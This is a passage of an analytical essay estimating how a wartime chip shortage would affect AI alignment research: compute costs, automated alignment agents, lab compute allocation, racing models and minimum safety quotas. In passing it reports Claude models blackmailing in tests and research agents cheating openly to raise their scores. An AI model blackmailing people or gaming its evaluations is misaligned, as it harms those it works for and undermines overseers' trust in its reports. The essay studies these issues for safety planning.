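The last set of conversations worked as well as one 28 times its size, although it looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader check of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers made the difference. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour went back up to 19 percent.

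In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Such gains also persisted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a small model.

Chip-hours and costs for this work are missing, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet 4, so suppose it uses 200 billion parameters for each token:

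6 × 200 billion × 85 million ≈ 10^20 operations

That is a millionth of the computation in a training run of 10^26 operations, or about 70 chip-hours on H100s. The 3-million-token version would take about two and a half chip-hours. The researchers also had to generate the text, test each model and try many versions that failed. But even a hundred training runs of the larger size would take a lab with a million chips less than half a minute.

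A freeze would not have stopped these experiments, and they didn't depend on the newest models. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had trained both on text from before it published the blackmail tests, so neither model could have read about them. The experiments did require access to Claude's weights, which people outside Anthropic don't have. A commenter on Hacker News, discussing *Teaching Claude Why*, pointed to similar Anthropic work on open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so outsiders can study at least some version of the question.

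Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Such evidence matters because the fault arose when training that had worked for earlier models was no longer enough. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which was adequate for models that people mainly chatted with but not for models that could use tools and act on their own.

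Safety training for a full production model is a larger job. It includes reinforcement learning in many simulated situations, and the authors think those situations have to become more varied as labs train models on a wider range of tasks. The amount of compute this takes is not public, but it probably grows with the compute used for the rest of a lab's training. If so, a freeze would hold back both safety training and other training.

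### When AI systems do the research

Someone had to think of all these experiments, and human researchers are in short supply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who have more promising ideas than people to work on them, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers". As long as that is true, losing some chips sets alignment research back only a little, because a team that is short of people won't solve many fewer problems if its experiments have to wait a day longer.

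Labs are trying to remove this bottleneck by having AI agents do the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how Wen and colleagues gave nine agents an open research problem, how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours. Running them and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Their best method recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervision and training on correct answers, much more than human researchers had recovered.

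For comparison, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is $18,000 about every 14 seconds.

Chen and colleagues estimate that each of their agents costs roughly $4 an hour, excluding experiments, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, so having a team work on one fault would cost up to $960. The training runs for one fault took about 80 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, they would cost $320, a third of the maximum cost of the agents. When experiments are this short, automated research can use more compute to run the agents than to run their experiments.

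The comparison with human researchers also favoured the agents. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The result is still striking evidence about cost, because a lab could run dozens of agents for the price of one person.

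In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten faults, so it did not measure most of what alignment training has to do. But Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower on general capability than the model it was trying to improve, which suggests that labs may not need their most expensive model for this kind of work. The trial's chip-hours are not given.

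Once AI agents do the research, a chip shortage will reduce the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments, because a lab can run only as many agents as its inference chips allow. If alignment research needs few chips today, that is partly because few people work on it.

The freeze would also limit agents more than a count of operations suggests. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over that year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips bring more memory and faster connections, which matter a great deal when a model works through a long task. If deliveries had stopped a year earlier, the world would have had 38 percent of the computing capacity it reached, but only 22 percent of the capacity to run agents.

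### More agents from the same chips

Cheaper models would make up for part of the loss. Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the same trend applied to research agents, a lab with a frozen stock of chips could run many more agents of a given skill level each year.

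The full 13-fold drop would not continue through a chip shortage, because some of it comes from newer chips and some from companies cutting their prices as competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower overall decline, of five to ten times a year, and attributes about a threefold decline to better algorithms. The decline from better algorithms would continue through a shortage, though it might slow down.

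Suppose that a lab's chip stock would have quadrupled in a year, and that better algorithms let each chip run three times as many agents of the same skill:

- Deliveries continue: 4 times the chips × 3 times the agents per chip = 12 times as many agents.
- Deliveries stop: the same chips × 3 times the agents per chip = 3 times as many agents.

The automated workforce still triples during the freeze, but it ends the year at a quarter of its planned size. Capability research would also have three-quarters fewer agents than planned. If agents did all the alignment and capability research and the lab kept dividing its chips as before, the shortage would slow both about equally, and alignment would gain nothing. The case that a freeze would help alignment is stronger now, while alignment research still depends mainly on people, and it weakens as labs automate more of the work.

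Labs could also run more agents by using weaker models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the chips that projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 would allow. They estimate tens to hundreds of millions with today's most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. On their figures, switching models gives roughly 10 to 60 times as many agents, a bigger difference than a year of chip growth would make. This helps only where the weaker model is good enough to understand the safety problem and work on it.

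Cutting the planned number of agents by three quarters would probably reduce progress by less than that, because agents repeat one another's work. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods by type and found that 98 percent of those for sycophancy used the same basic approach and 95 percent of those for power seeking belonged to one family. More agents would mostly have tried further variations on these approaches.

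Larger experiments would require much more computing power. The agents could try about 160 methods per fault because each attempt took half an hour on one chip. If a harder fault needed 64 chips for three days per attempt, 160 attempts would take about 740,000 chip-hours, or about 9,000 times as much. A lab with a million chips could supply that in 45 minutes, but a safety team with 1,000 chips would need a month and might have trouble keeping its chips during a shortage.

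### Choosing which experiments to run

A team that can run only a few experiments needs to choose them well. *TastyBench*, a project to measure the research judgement of AI models, calls good judgement a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more with fewer chips. AI models are not yet good at choosing experiments in alignment research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell better safety proposals from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 research proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship programme, worked out what question each one answered, and wrote new proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored these from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed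 by at least two points.

Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 percentage points.

Human judgement is also an unreliable standard, since researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and without the filter for confidence. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that the researchers seemed to have had about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time. Still, the test suggests that labs shouldn't yet leave the choice of safety projects to AI.

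Choosing research projects poorly wastes compute. Suppose a lab always picks between one project worth running and one that isn't. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time finds 77 good projects per 100 that the lab runs. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time finds 60, so the lab would need 28 percent more compute to get the same number of good projects.

This seems to conflict with a result from Chen and colleagues. They compared 30 runs that started from human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. This is probably because the experiments took little time and computing power and had clear scores. An agent that can try 160 methods doesn't need to know in advance which will work. Judgement matters much more when an experiment takes weeks or no benchmark can measure whether it succeeded.

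People also have to check what the agents produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

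Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research whose mistakes people can't recognise, because a thousand agents could then produce a thousand convincing errors. Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the methods people use to check such work, which would take still more compute. But where human checking limits the pace of research, a lab with a quarter of its planned agents might lose little, because nobody would have had time to read the missing agents' work.

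### Researchers outside the labs

University groups, non-profits and independent researchers do a good deal of alignment research, and most of them rent chips, share a university cluster or depend on donated access. A chip shortage would affect renters first. After GPU rental prices rose 30 percent in early 2026, a fixed grant bought 23 percent fewer chip-hours. If a war tripled the price, the same grant would buy a third as many chip-hours.

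Safety non-profits, which earn nothing from their chips, would be bidding against companies that can pay far more. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed how the two labs earn more from each chip than anyone else and can therefore outbid everyone. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, also finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, even without a war.

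Price changes in 2026 helped researchers who test models through a company's paid service but raised costs for those who train their own. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell while GPU rental prices rose. In a severe shortage, the first group could lose this advantage, because AI companies could raise their prices or limit how much each customer may use.

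Academics had little compute to begin with. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100s. The survey is small and two years old, and it covers AI research in general, so it doesn't give separate figures for alignment researchers.

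Public programmes fill part of the gap. Since 2024, the United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government computers and on services that companies donate. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100. That is about 0.3 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but it provides over 100,000 chip-hours a day and could repeat the *Gemma Scope* project in less than nine hours. Chips that a university or government already owns would keep running through a freeze whatever happened to rental prices, unless a government at war diverted them to other uses.

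Labs could also donate compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring frontier companies to use a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, for safety research whose results they publish, or to give that share to safety non-profits. No such rule exists, and a company that can't buy new chips would have more reason to keep the ones it has.

| Type of work | Compute need | Likely effect of a freeze in supply |
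|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and conceptual work | Close to none; figures missing | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning small open models | Half a chip-hour per method, about 800 for 1,601 methods (Chen and colleagues) | Little for groups that own chips; renters can run fewer experiments |
| Interpretability | About 45,000 chip-hours for a large project on models of 2 to 27 billion parameters; figures for frontier models missing | Little inside labs; large projects move out of reach for outsiders |
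| Testing frontier models | From cents for a short exam to perhaps millions of dollars for rare faults in long tasks | Little at first, since fewer new models need testing; thorough tests suffer if inference becomes scarce |
| Training interventions on frontier models | Roughly 3 to 70 chip-hours per fine-tuning run, by estimate; full production training missing | Little for experiments; full safety training stops growing along with other training |
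| Automated alignment research | $4 per agent-hour without experiments, or $22 with them, for as many agents as a lab chooses to run | Large: perhaps a quarter of the planned agents after a year, though better algorithms still add to their number |

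## How AI companies would divide scarce chips

Most of the alignment experiments published in 2026 would fit on a small fraction of a frontier lab's chips, but this helps only if the lab lets researchers keep that fraction. In a shortage, every team would want more compute than it had, and little besides the company's own judgement would stop managers from moving chips away from safety research.

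### Three uses for the same chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research (work that makes models less likely to cause harm) and serving customers. While a chip is being used for one of these, it is unavailable for the other two.

Monitoring doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because the systems that watch a lab's own AI agents run all day, like a product, but exist for safety. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) [Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development]. Monitoring takes more compute as labs run more agents, and a lab short of chips could save some by checking less.

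### What the labs' accounts show

The most direct figure for the share of compute used for safety comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to track how labs allocate their compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI systems used about 12 percent.

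The 6 percent figure is rough. It covers a single week, so a large training run that began or ended that week could have changed it a good deal, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Safety work is also broader than alignment research, so the alignment share was probably lower. But Anthropic says, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a small share of the chips doesn't mean an equally small effort.

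The figure for safety work is also a share of research compute, which is only part of a lab's total. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took two thirds of all compute, safety work took about 4 percent of the total. For a lab with a million H100s, that is 40,000 chips, enough to repeat all 1,601 training runs by Chen and colleagues in a little over a minute.

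OpenAI has no comparable safety figure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that about three quarters of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending had gone to research and development. Gan collects this estimate and several others:

| Lab and period | Research and development | Paying customers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% of compute spending | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% of compute spending | – | – |
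| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% of compute spending | At most 38% of compute spending | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | – | At most 27% of compute spending | – |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | – | – | About 6% of research compute |

The research and development figures measure dollars rather than chip-hours and include some safety work. They also change quickly. OpenAI's research share fell by a third in one year, so the 2024 estimate is a poor guide to what the company does now.

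Anthropic's published accounts would not show whether it had cut its safety team's chips. In October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies need before selling shares to the public. In the passages Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which managers can shift between customers, research and the company's own needs. It plans and assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Managers could therefore halve the safety team's chips without breaking a contract or changing the published accounts.

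### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to commit itself to reserving compute for alignment research. It announced a team for "superalignment", meaning the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. OpenAI could not have blamed a hardware slowdown, because its compute was growing about fourfold a year.

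Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. On Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was about 20,000 H100s, or about 1 percent of what it had two years later. (The word "secured" may have covered chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger.) A supply freeze would at least stop this dilution, because a fixed number of chips stays the same share of a stock that isn't growing.

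The episode is only one case, and the company was under less pressure than it would be in a war. Still, a public promise with no auditor and no penalty for breaking it gave the alignment team very little protection.

### When compute gets more expensive

Scarce chips are expensive chips, even for a lab that already has them, because it could sell the same chip-hours to customers at the higher price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of what a higher price does to safety when labs are racing each other. Each lab buys compute at price *r* and splits it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ:

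p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here *p* is the performance of the lab's system, *s* is its safety, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent α sets how strongly safety responds to compute, and β does the same for performance. The exponent θ sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If θ is 1, a lab that doubles performance halves its safety unless it adds safety compute.

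A lab's safety, *s*, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance. A lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of all the labs' performance. The winner collects a prize only if no lab causes a disaster. Each lab picks the two amounts of compute that give it the best expected result, given what its rivals pick.

For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes the world safer if and only if

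θ > α/β

To see why, suppose a price rise leads a lab to buy half as much compute for both purposes. Halving the safety compute multiplies *s* by 0.5^α, which lowers it. But the system is also weaker and so easier to make safe, which multiplies *s* by 0.5^(−θβ) and raises it. Overall, *s* rises when θβ is larger than α.

The condition concerns how safe the systems are, which can move in a different direction from how much labs spend on safety. The table below shows the solutions to the equations for two identical labs when the price of compute doubles. In both columns, α and β are set to 0.5, and a lab is assumed to lose only the prize in a disaster.

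| | θ = 0.5 (below α/β) | θ = 2 (above α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in safety compute | −48% | −52% |
| Change in performance compute | −54% | −36% |
| Safety's share of the lab's compute | 33% → 36% | 67% → 60% |
| Chance that a given lab causes no disaster | 80% → 78% | 80% → 81% |

Labs cut safety compute by about half in both cases. When θ is low, they cut performance compute even more, so the safety share rises, but the systems become slightly less safe. When θ is high, the safety share falls, but the systems become slightly safer because they are weaker. The starting shares are far above what any real lab spends, so only the directions of these changes matter. Someone who looked only at a lab's published safety share during a shortage could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the safety of its systems.

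Nobody has measured θ well, and there is much less evidence on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Most current alignment experiments are cheap, which suggests that safety responds only weakly to extra compute today and that α is therefore small. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the condition holds for any θ above 0.2, and expensive compute probably helps. Once AI agents do most alignment research, more chips will mean more researchers and a larger α, so a price rise will be more likely to do harm.

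The model leaves out time, which is the main reason to hope that a shortage would help. Its labs choose only once and can't drop out of the race, and a higher price doesn't delay anything. The results are patterns found by solving the equations numerically for many combinations of values, not proofs.

A war would raise the price of compute more for some labs than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, as Epoch AI points out, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. A government might also give one lab its rivals' chips. Jensen and colleagues find that a modest advantage of this kind can make a disaster more likely, since the favoured lab pushes ahead and the others cut corners on safety to keep up. This can happen even when the favoured lab is somewhat more careful than its competitors. A very large advantage has the opposite effect, because the rivals are no longer a threat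 and the leader can use its cheap compute for safety until a disaster becomes very unlikely. This second result strictly holds only if the leader wants speed solely in order to win, and not also because it wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

### Why safety might go first

Competition is the main reason to expect AI companies to cut alignment researchers' access to chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems develop their successors, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A lab that sees its position this way would cut chips for capabilities research last.

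Anthropic, the lab that talks most about safety, has already loosened a safety pledge to compete with other AI companies, and it did so while chip supplies were still growing. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete with Its AI Peers*, Sarah Myers West describes the lab's original responsible scaling policy as a pledge to stop building if its tools outstripped its ability to control them.

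Financial pressure would also draw chips away from safety research, though toward customers instead of capability research. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, and would bring in more per chip-hour in a shortage, while safety research earns nothing directly. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, and Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. A lab would presumably owe nothing for chips that never arrived, but it would still owe rent on the ones it was using.

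Anthropic, however, had $131 billion in cash on hand, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. A lab with that much money could go a long time before it had to choose between paying its safety team and covering basic expenses. A company that had borrowed to build data centres and then had no chips to put in them would face that choice sooner.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 also suggests that customers would not automatically get priority for scarce chips. According to the filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded the capacity available, yet the upper bound on paying customers' share of compute spending fell from 38 to 27 percent. Gan infers that Anthropic holds back compute it could sell to customers so that it can use the chips for research, which implies that it values research compute above the revenue that compute would earn. The inference is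 somewhat shaky because both percentages are upper bounds and free users are counted under research. If it is right, Anthropic protects capability research, and both safety research and customers have to compete with it for chips.

### Why it might survive

A lab would gain little by cutting safety research, and that is the research's best protection. If safety takes 6 percent of research compute, closing the whole programme gives capability researchers 6.4 percent more chips. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, because each extra experiment adds less than the last. On that assumption, the lab would move about 3 percent faster and gain a little over two weeks in 18 months. That wouldn't make up for losing three quarters of the compute it had expected to have by the end of the year.

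The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how much a lab slows down when it shifts compute to safety. Gan's baseline lab uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers, and its compute doubles every six months. It takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the second milestone by about 0.11 months, or three days, and gives the safety team a fifth more compute.

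Shifting the same point to safety would delay a lab more in a freeze. A growing lab that falls behind has more chips by the time it reaches the later steps, so it makes up part of the delay. Without that growth, and with the same 18 months as a starting point, the equations give a delay of 0.18 months, or about five and a half days. That is still small, but it is 60 percent longer than the delay with growth.

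Safety work also earns money indirectly, because companies that give AI agents access to their systems want agents that don't lie about their work, delete files or cheat on tests. Customers who pay more for scarce compute would probably care more about this, since each failed task would waste more money. According to Gan, Anthropic said in its filing that it has delayed releases and initially limited access to models so that safety measures could keep up.

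But customers don't protect all safety research equally, because they notice when an agent cheats on today's tasks but can't tell whether a lab is working out how to supervise systems that don't exist yet. Similarly, AI Futures Project concedes that the rules it proposes to keep near-term risk low may not do enough to encourage long-run alignment research. A lab under pressure could keep its stated safety share steady while moving people and chips from long-run research to reliability.

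Anthropic has some legal protection too. As a public benefit corporation, it must have directors who balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and it gives a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the general authority to elect most of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that this does much for safety, because the trust looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The directors' duty to balance interests also doesn't specify how many chips safety research should get.

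Losing part of the safety compute would also slow safety research less than proportionally. In Gan's baseline, half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Halving the safety chips would therefore slow learning by about 15 percent. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they fit the evidence that alignment research currently depends more on people than on chips.

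In the first year of a shortage, labs seem most likely to leave existing safety teams with roughly the chips they have, cancel planned increases, and steer the work toward faults that customers care about. Deep cuts become more likely if the shortage lasts long enough for a rival to catch up, or if a lab starts to rely on thousands of AI agents for alignment research. Those agents would use so many chips that cutting safety research would free up a large number for other work.

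### Military claims on chips

In a war, the government could become a fourth claimant. The Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, has let presidents put defence orders ahead of all others and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used it to order ventilators from General Motors. A government could use similar powers to claim new chips from factories or computing time in cloud companies' data centres.

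The armed forces' demand for chips is hard to estimate. Most weapons run on older, simpler chips, which would be scarce for separate reasons. Frontier AI chips would be more useful for analysing intelligence, planning operations, and attacking or defending computer networks. Much of that work is inference on existing models, so to a lab the armed forces might resemble any other customer, except that they can get priority.

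Suppose that a lab has 66 percent of its compute in capability research, 4 percent in safety and 30 percent in serving customers, and the government claims a fifth of the total. The effect on safety depends on who gives up the chips:

- Customers give up all of it: safety keeps its 4 percent.
- Every use shrinks by a fifth: safety falls to 3.2 percent.
- Safety gives up everything it has: the lab still has to find four fifths of the chips elsewhere.

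A government that wanted stronger models quickly would be a bigger threat to safety research than one that wanted to run the current ones. It might avoid taking chips from capability research, and would then have to take them from customers and safety research. But military officers have strong reasons to want systems that follow orders and don't fail in strange ways. Like demand from commercial customers, their demand would help some kinds of alignment research but favor work on problems that are already visible.

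### How much lead a lab can spend

A lab that is ahead can slow down a little without being overtaken. In the worked example that Gan borrows from AI Futures Project, this slack is about 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. A chip shortage would lengthen or shorten it, depending on whether the shortage hits China as hard as the United States.

An American lab with a lead worth 12 months of progress at the peacetime pace could stop all capability research for 12 months before a Chinese rival working at that pace caught up. If the shortage halved the rival's speed, the American lab could stop for 24 months. But if the shortage halved only the American lab's speed, the rival would catch up after 24 months even though the American lab had never stopped, and none of that time would have gone to extra safety work.

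The United States and China would both lose chip supply in a war over Taiwan, though China would keep its own factories unless they were bombed. The United States would start with more chips, so its lead might hold or even grow at first. That lead would be at risk later if China's factories expanded faster than the ones replacing Taiwan's.

Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage should have the same effect. Tighter wartime security would slow China further by preventing more of this copying.

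Labs' and officials' beliefs about America's lead over China matter as much as the lead itself. AI Futures Project would let American companies run greater risks if China accelerated, and officials at war would probably do the same on less evidence. In wartime each side hides its data centres and exaggerates its strength. An American official who can't tell whether the lead is 6 months or 18 has good reason to plan for 6, and the share of chips set aside for safety, which seemed acceptable before the war, starts to look too large.

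### Minimum shares for safety

A rule could set the division instead of leaving it to the labs. AI Futures Project would combine its 25 percent minimum for published safety research with a 70 percent minimum for serving outside customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

Such a rule would greatly change how a lab like Anthropic divides its compute. In early 2026, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending, and safety used perhaps 4 percent of its compute. The customer share would more than double, the safety share would grow about sixfold, and capability research would shrink from most of the compute to a small fraction. AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum lower, at around 5 percent, and raise it only if the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress. A 5 percent minimum would change very little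 at Anthropic, but it would stop the company from cutting safety in a crisis, and a chip shortage makes that protection necessary.

An inspector must be able to tell whether a lab is complying. Customer use is the easier part to check, but a lab could pay an outside company to generate training data with the lab's models and count that as customer use. AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and that auditors go in with the same access as a privileged employee.

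Safety research is harder to check because most research mixes safety and capabilities. For example, an experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions better makes it both safer and more useful. AI Futures Project proposes checking whether the lab published the work rather than judging whether it was about safety. The lab would publish all its results, and all its code except approved parts, such as code that reveals a model's design. A lab that counted capability research toward its safety share would then pay for the chips and give the findings to every competitor. The drawback is that a lab might keep its best models and code out of safety experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter. Alternatively, auditors could review unpublished safety work and estimate its commercial value to the lab.

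Under the system Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job, and the code or model it used. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals along with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the result.

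Larsen and Dean think that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of a lab's compute, it is accurate enough to enforce a 25 percent minimum, but the error is larger than the entire share Anthropic now uses for safety. An auditor could not tell a lab that kept its 4 percent from one that had dropped to nothing. Enforcing a 5 percent minimum would require more detailed records or the publication rule, which makes labs publish their safety work.

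Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or say who should give it up. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and track measures including how it allocates compute. This would make a cut to safety research's compute visible, a safeguard OpenAI's alignment team didn't have in 2023, but it would not forbid one.

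### Could a government adopt minimums during a war?

In some ways, a war would make minimums easier to impose and enforce. Governments at war already ration scarce goods, so telling a company how to use its chips would be a much smaller step than in peacetime. A frozen stock of chips is also easier to count than one that triples every year, because no new data centres open and inspectors can check each month's records against the last. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require some kind of pacing almost immediately, with little preparation.

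However, the details are poorly suited to wartime. The publication rule would require American labs to release safety code and results that China could read. The customer minimum would require them to set aside 70 percent of their compute for the public while the armed forces were asking for more, unless the government counted as a customer. Leaving only 5 percent for capability research would be very hard to defend to a president who believed China was catching up.

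The think tank IFP favours a conditional rule, which might be easier to accept. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the risky work to customers or to safety. In a war, the rule would not affect capability research for as long as it looked safe. Someone would also have to decide that the threshold had been passed, and would be under enormous pressure in wartime.

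A low safety minimum with auditors who hold security clearances looks more realistic than the full 70 and 25 percent. If the minimum were 5 percent of all compute, a lab like Anthropic would have to devote about one percentage point more to safety than it seems to now, and would lose several days over a year and a half on Gan's figures. The rule would have to say whether it counts chips before or after the military takes its share, since a minimum share of whatever is left shrinks with every new claim. It would also be far easier to pass before a crisis. Building logging systems and training auditors takes time, and a lab that has never kept such records could not produce them in the first weeks of a blockade.

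## What extra years are worth to alignment research

Suppose a chip shortage delays dangerous AI by a year, and labs let their safety teams keep the chips they have. The value of that year depends on what is holding alignment research back. If research is mainly short of labor, a lab could get the same results without any delay by hiring more people or running more AI agents. If some steps have to wait for earlier ones, extra labor can't replace the year.

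### Work that people can't share out

In 2022, Nate Soares used a toy model to argue that alignment research needs calendar time, or serial time. In the model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Researchers can work on these four at the same time, but they can't finish any of them sooner, however many people help. Forty people could therefore solve the whole problem in 25 years, and 4,000 people would need just as long.

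A two-year delay has the following effects on the 25-year pieces:

| Dangerous AI is due in | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years | One year too short | Finished with a year to spare |
| 26 years | Finished with a year to spare | Finished with 3 years to spare |
| 40 years | Finished with 15 years to spare | Finished with 17 years to spare |

The delay changes the outcome only when AI is 24 years away. Soares was more interested in the 26-year case, where he considered the effect of speeding AI up. He argued that bringing AI forward from 26 years to 24 ruins the project, even if the same work also completes all 900 shareable person-years. He was answering researchers who defended capability work on the grounds that it helped alignment even more than it advanced capabilities.

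Call the time until dangerous AI *T*, the length of the longest piece *S*, and the delay *d*. The chance that the delay makes the difference is

P(T < S ≤ T + d)

Nobody knows *S*. If it is equally likely to be anything from zero to 25 years, each year of delay adds 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, as long as AI is due within that range. Using a range is more sensible than picking a single number, although this range is still a guess.

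Few people in AI now expect to wait 24 years. Dividing everything by ten gives a version for short timelines, in which the longest pieces take two and a half years. A year of frozen compute would delay progress by about half a year, on the estimate that looked most plausible for a shortage starting today. In the rescaled model, that half-year has these effects:

- AI due in 1.5 years arrives in 2, and the research is still half a year short.
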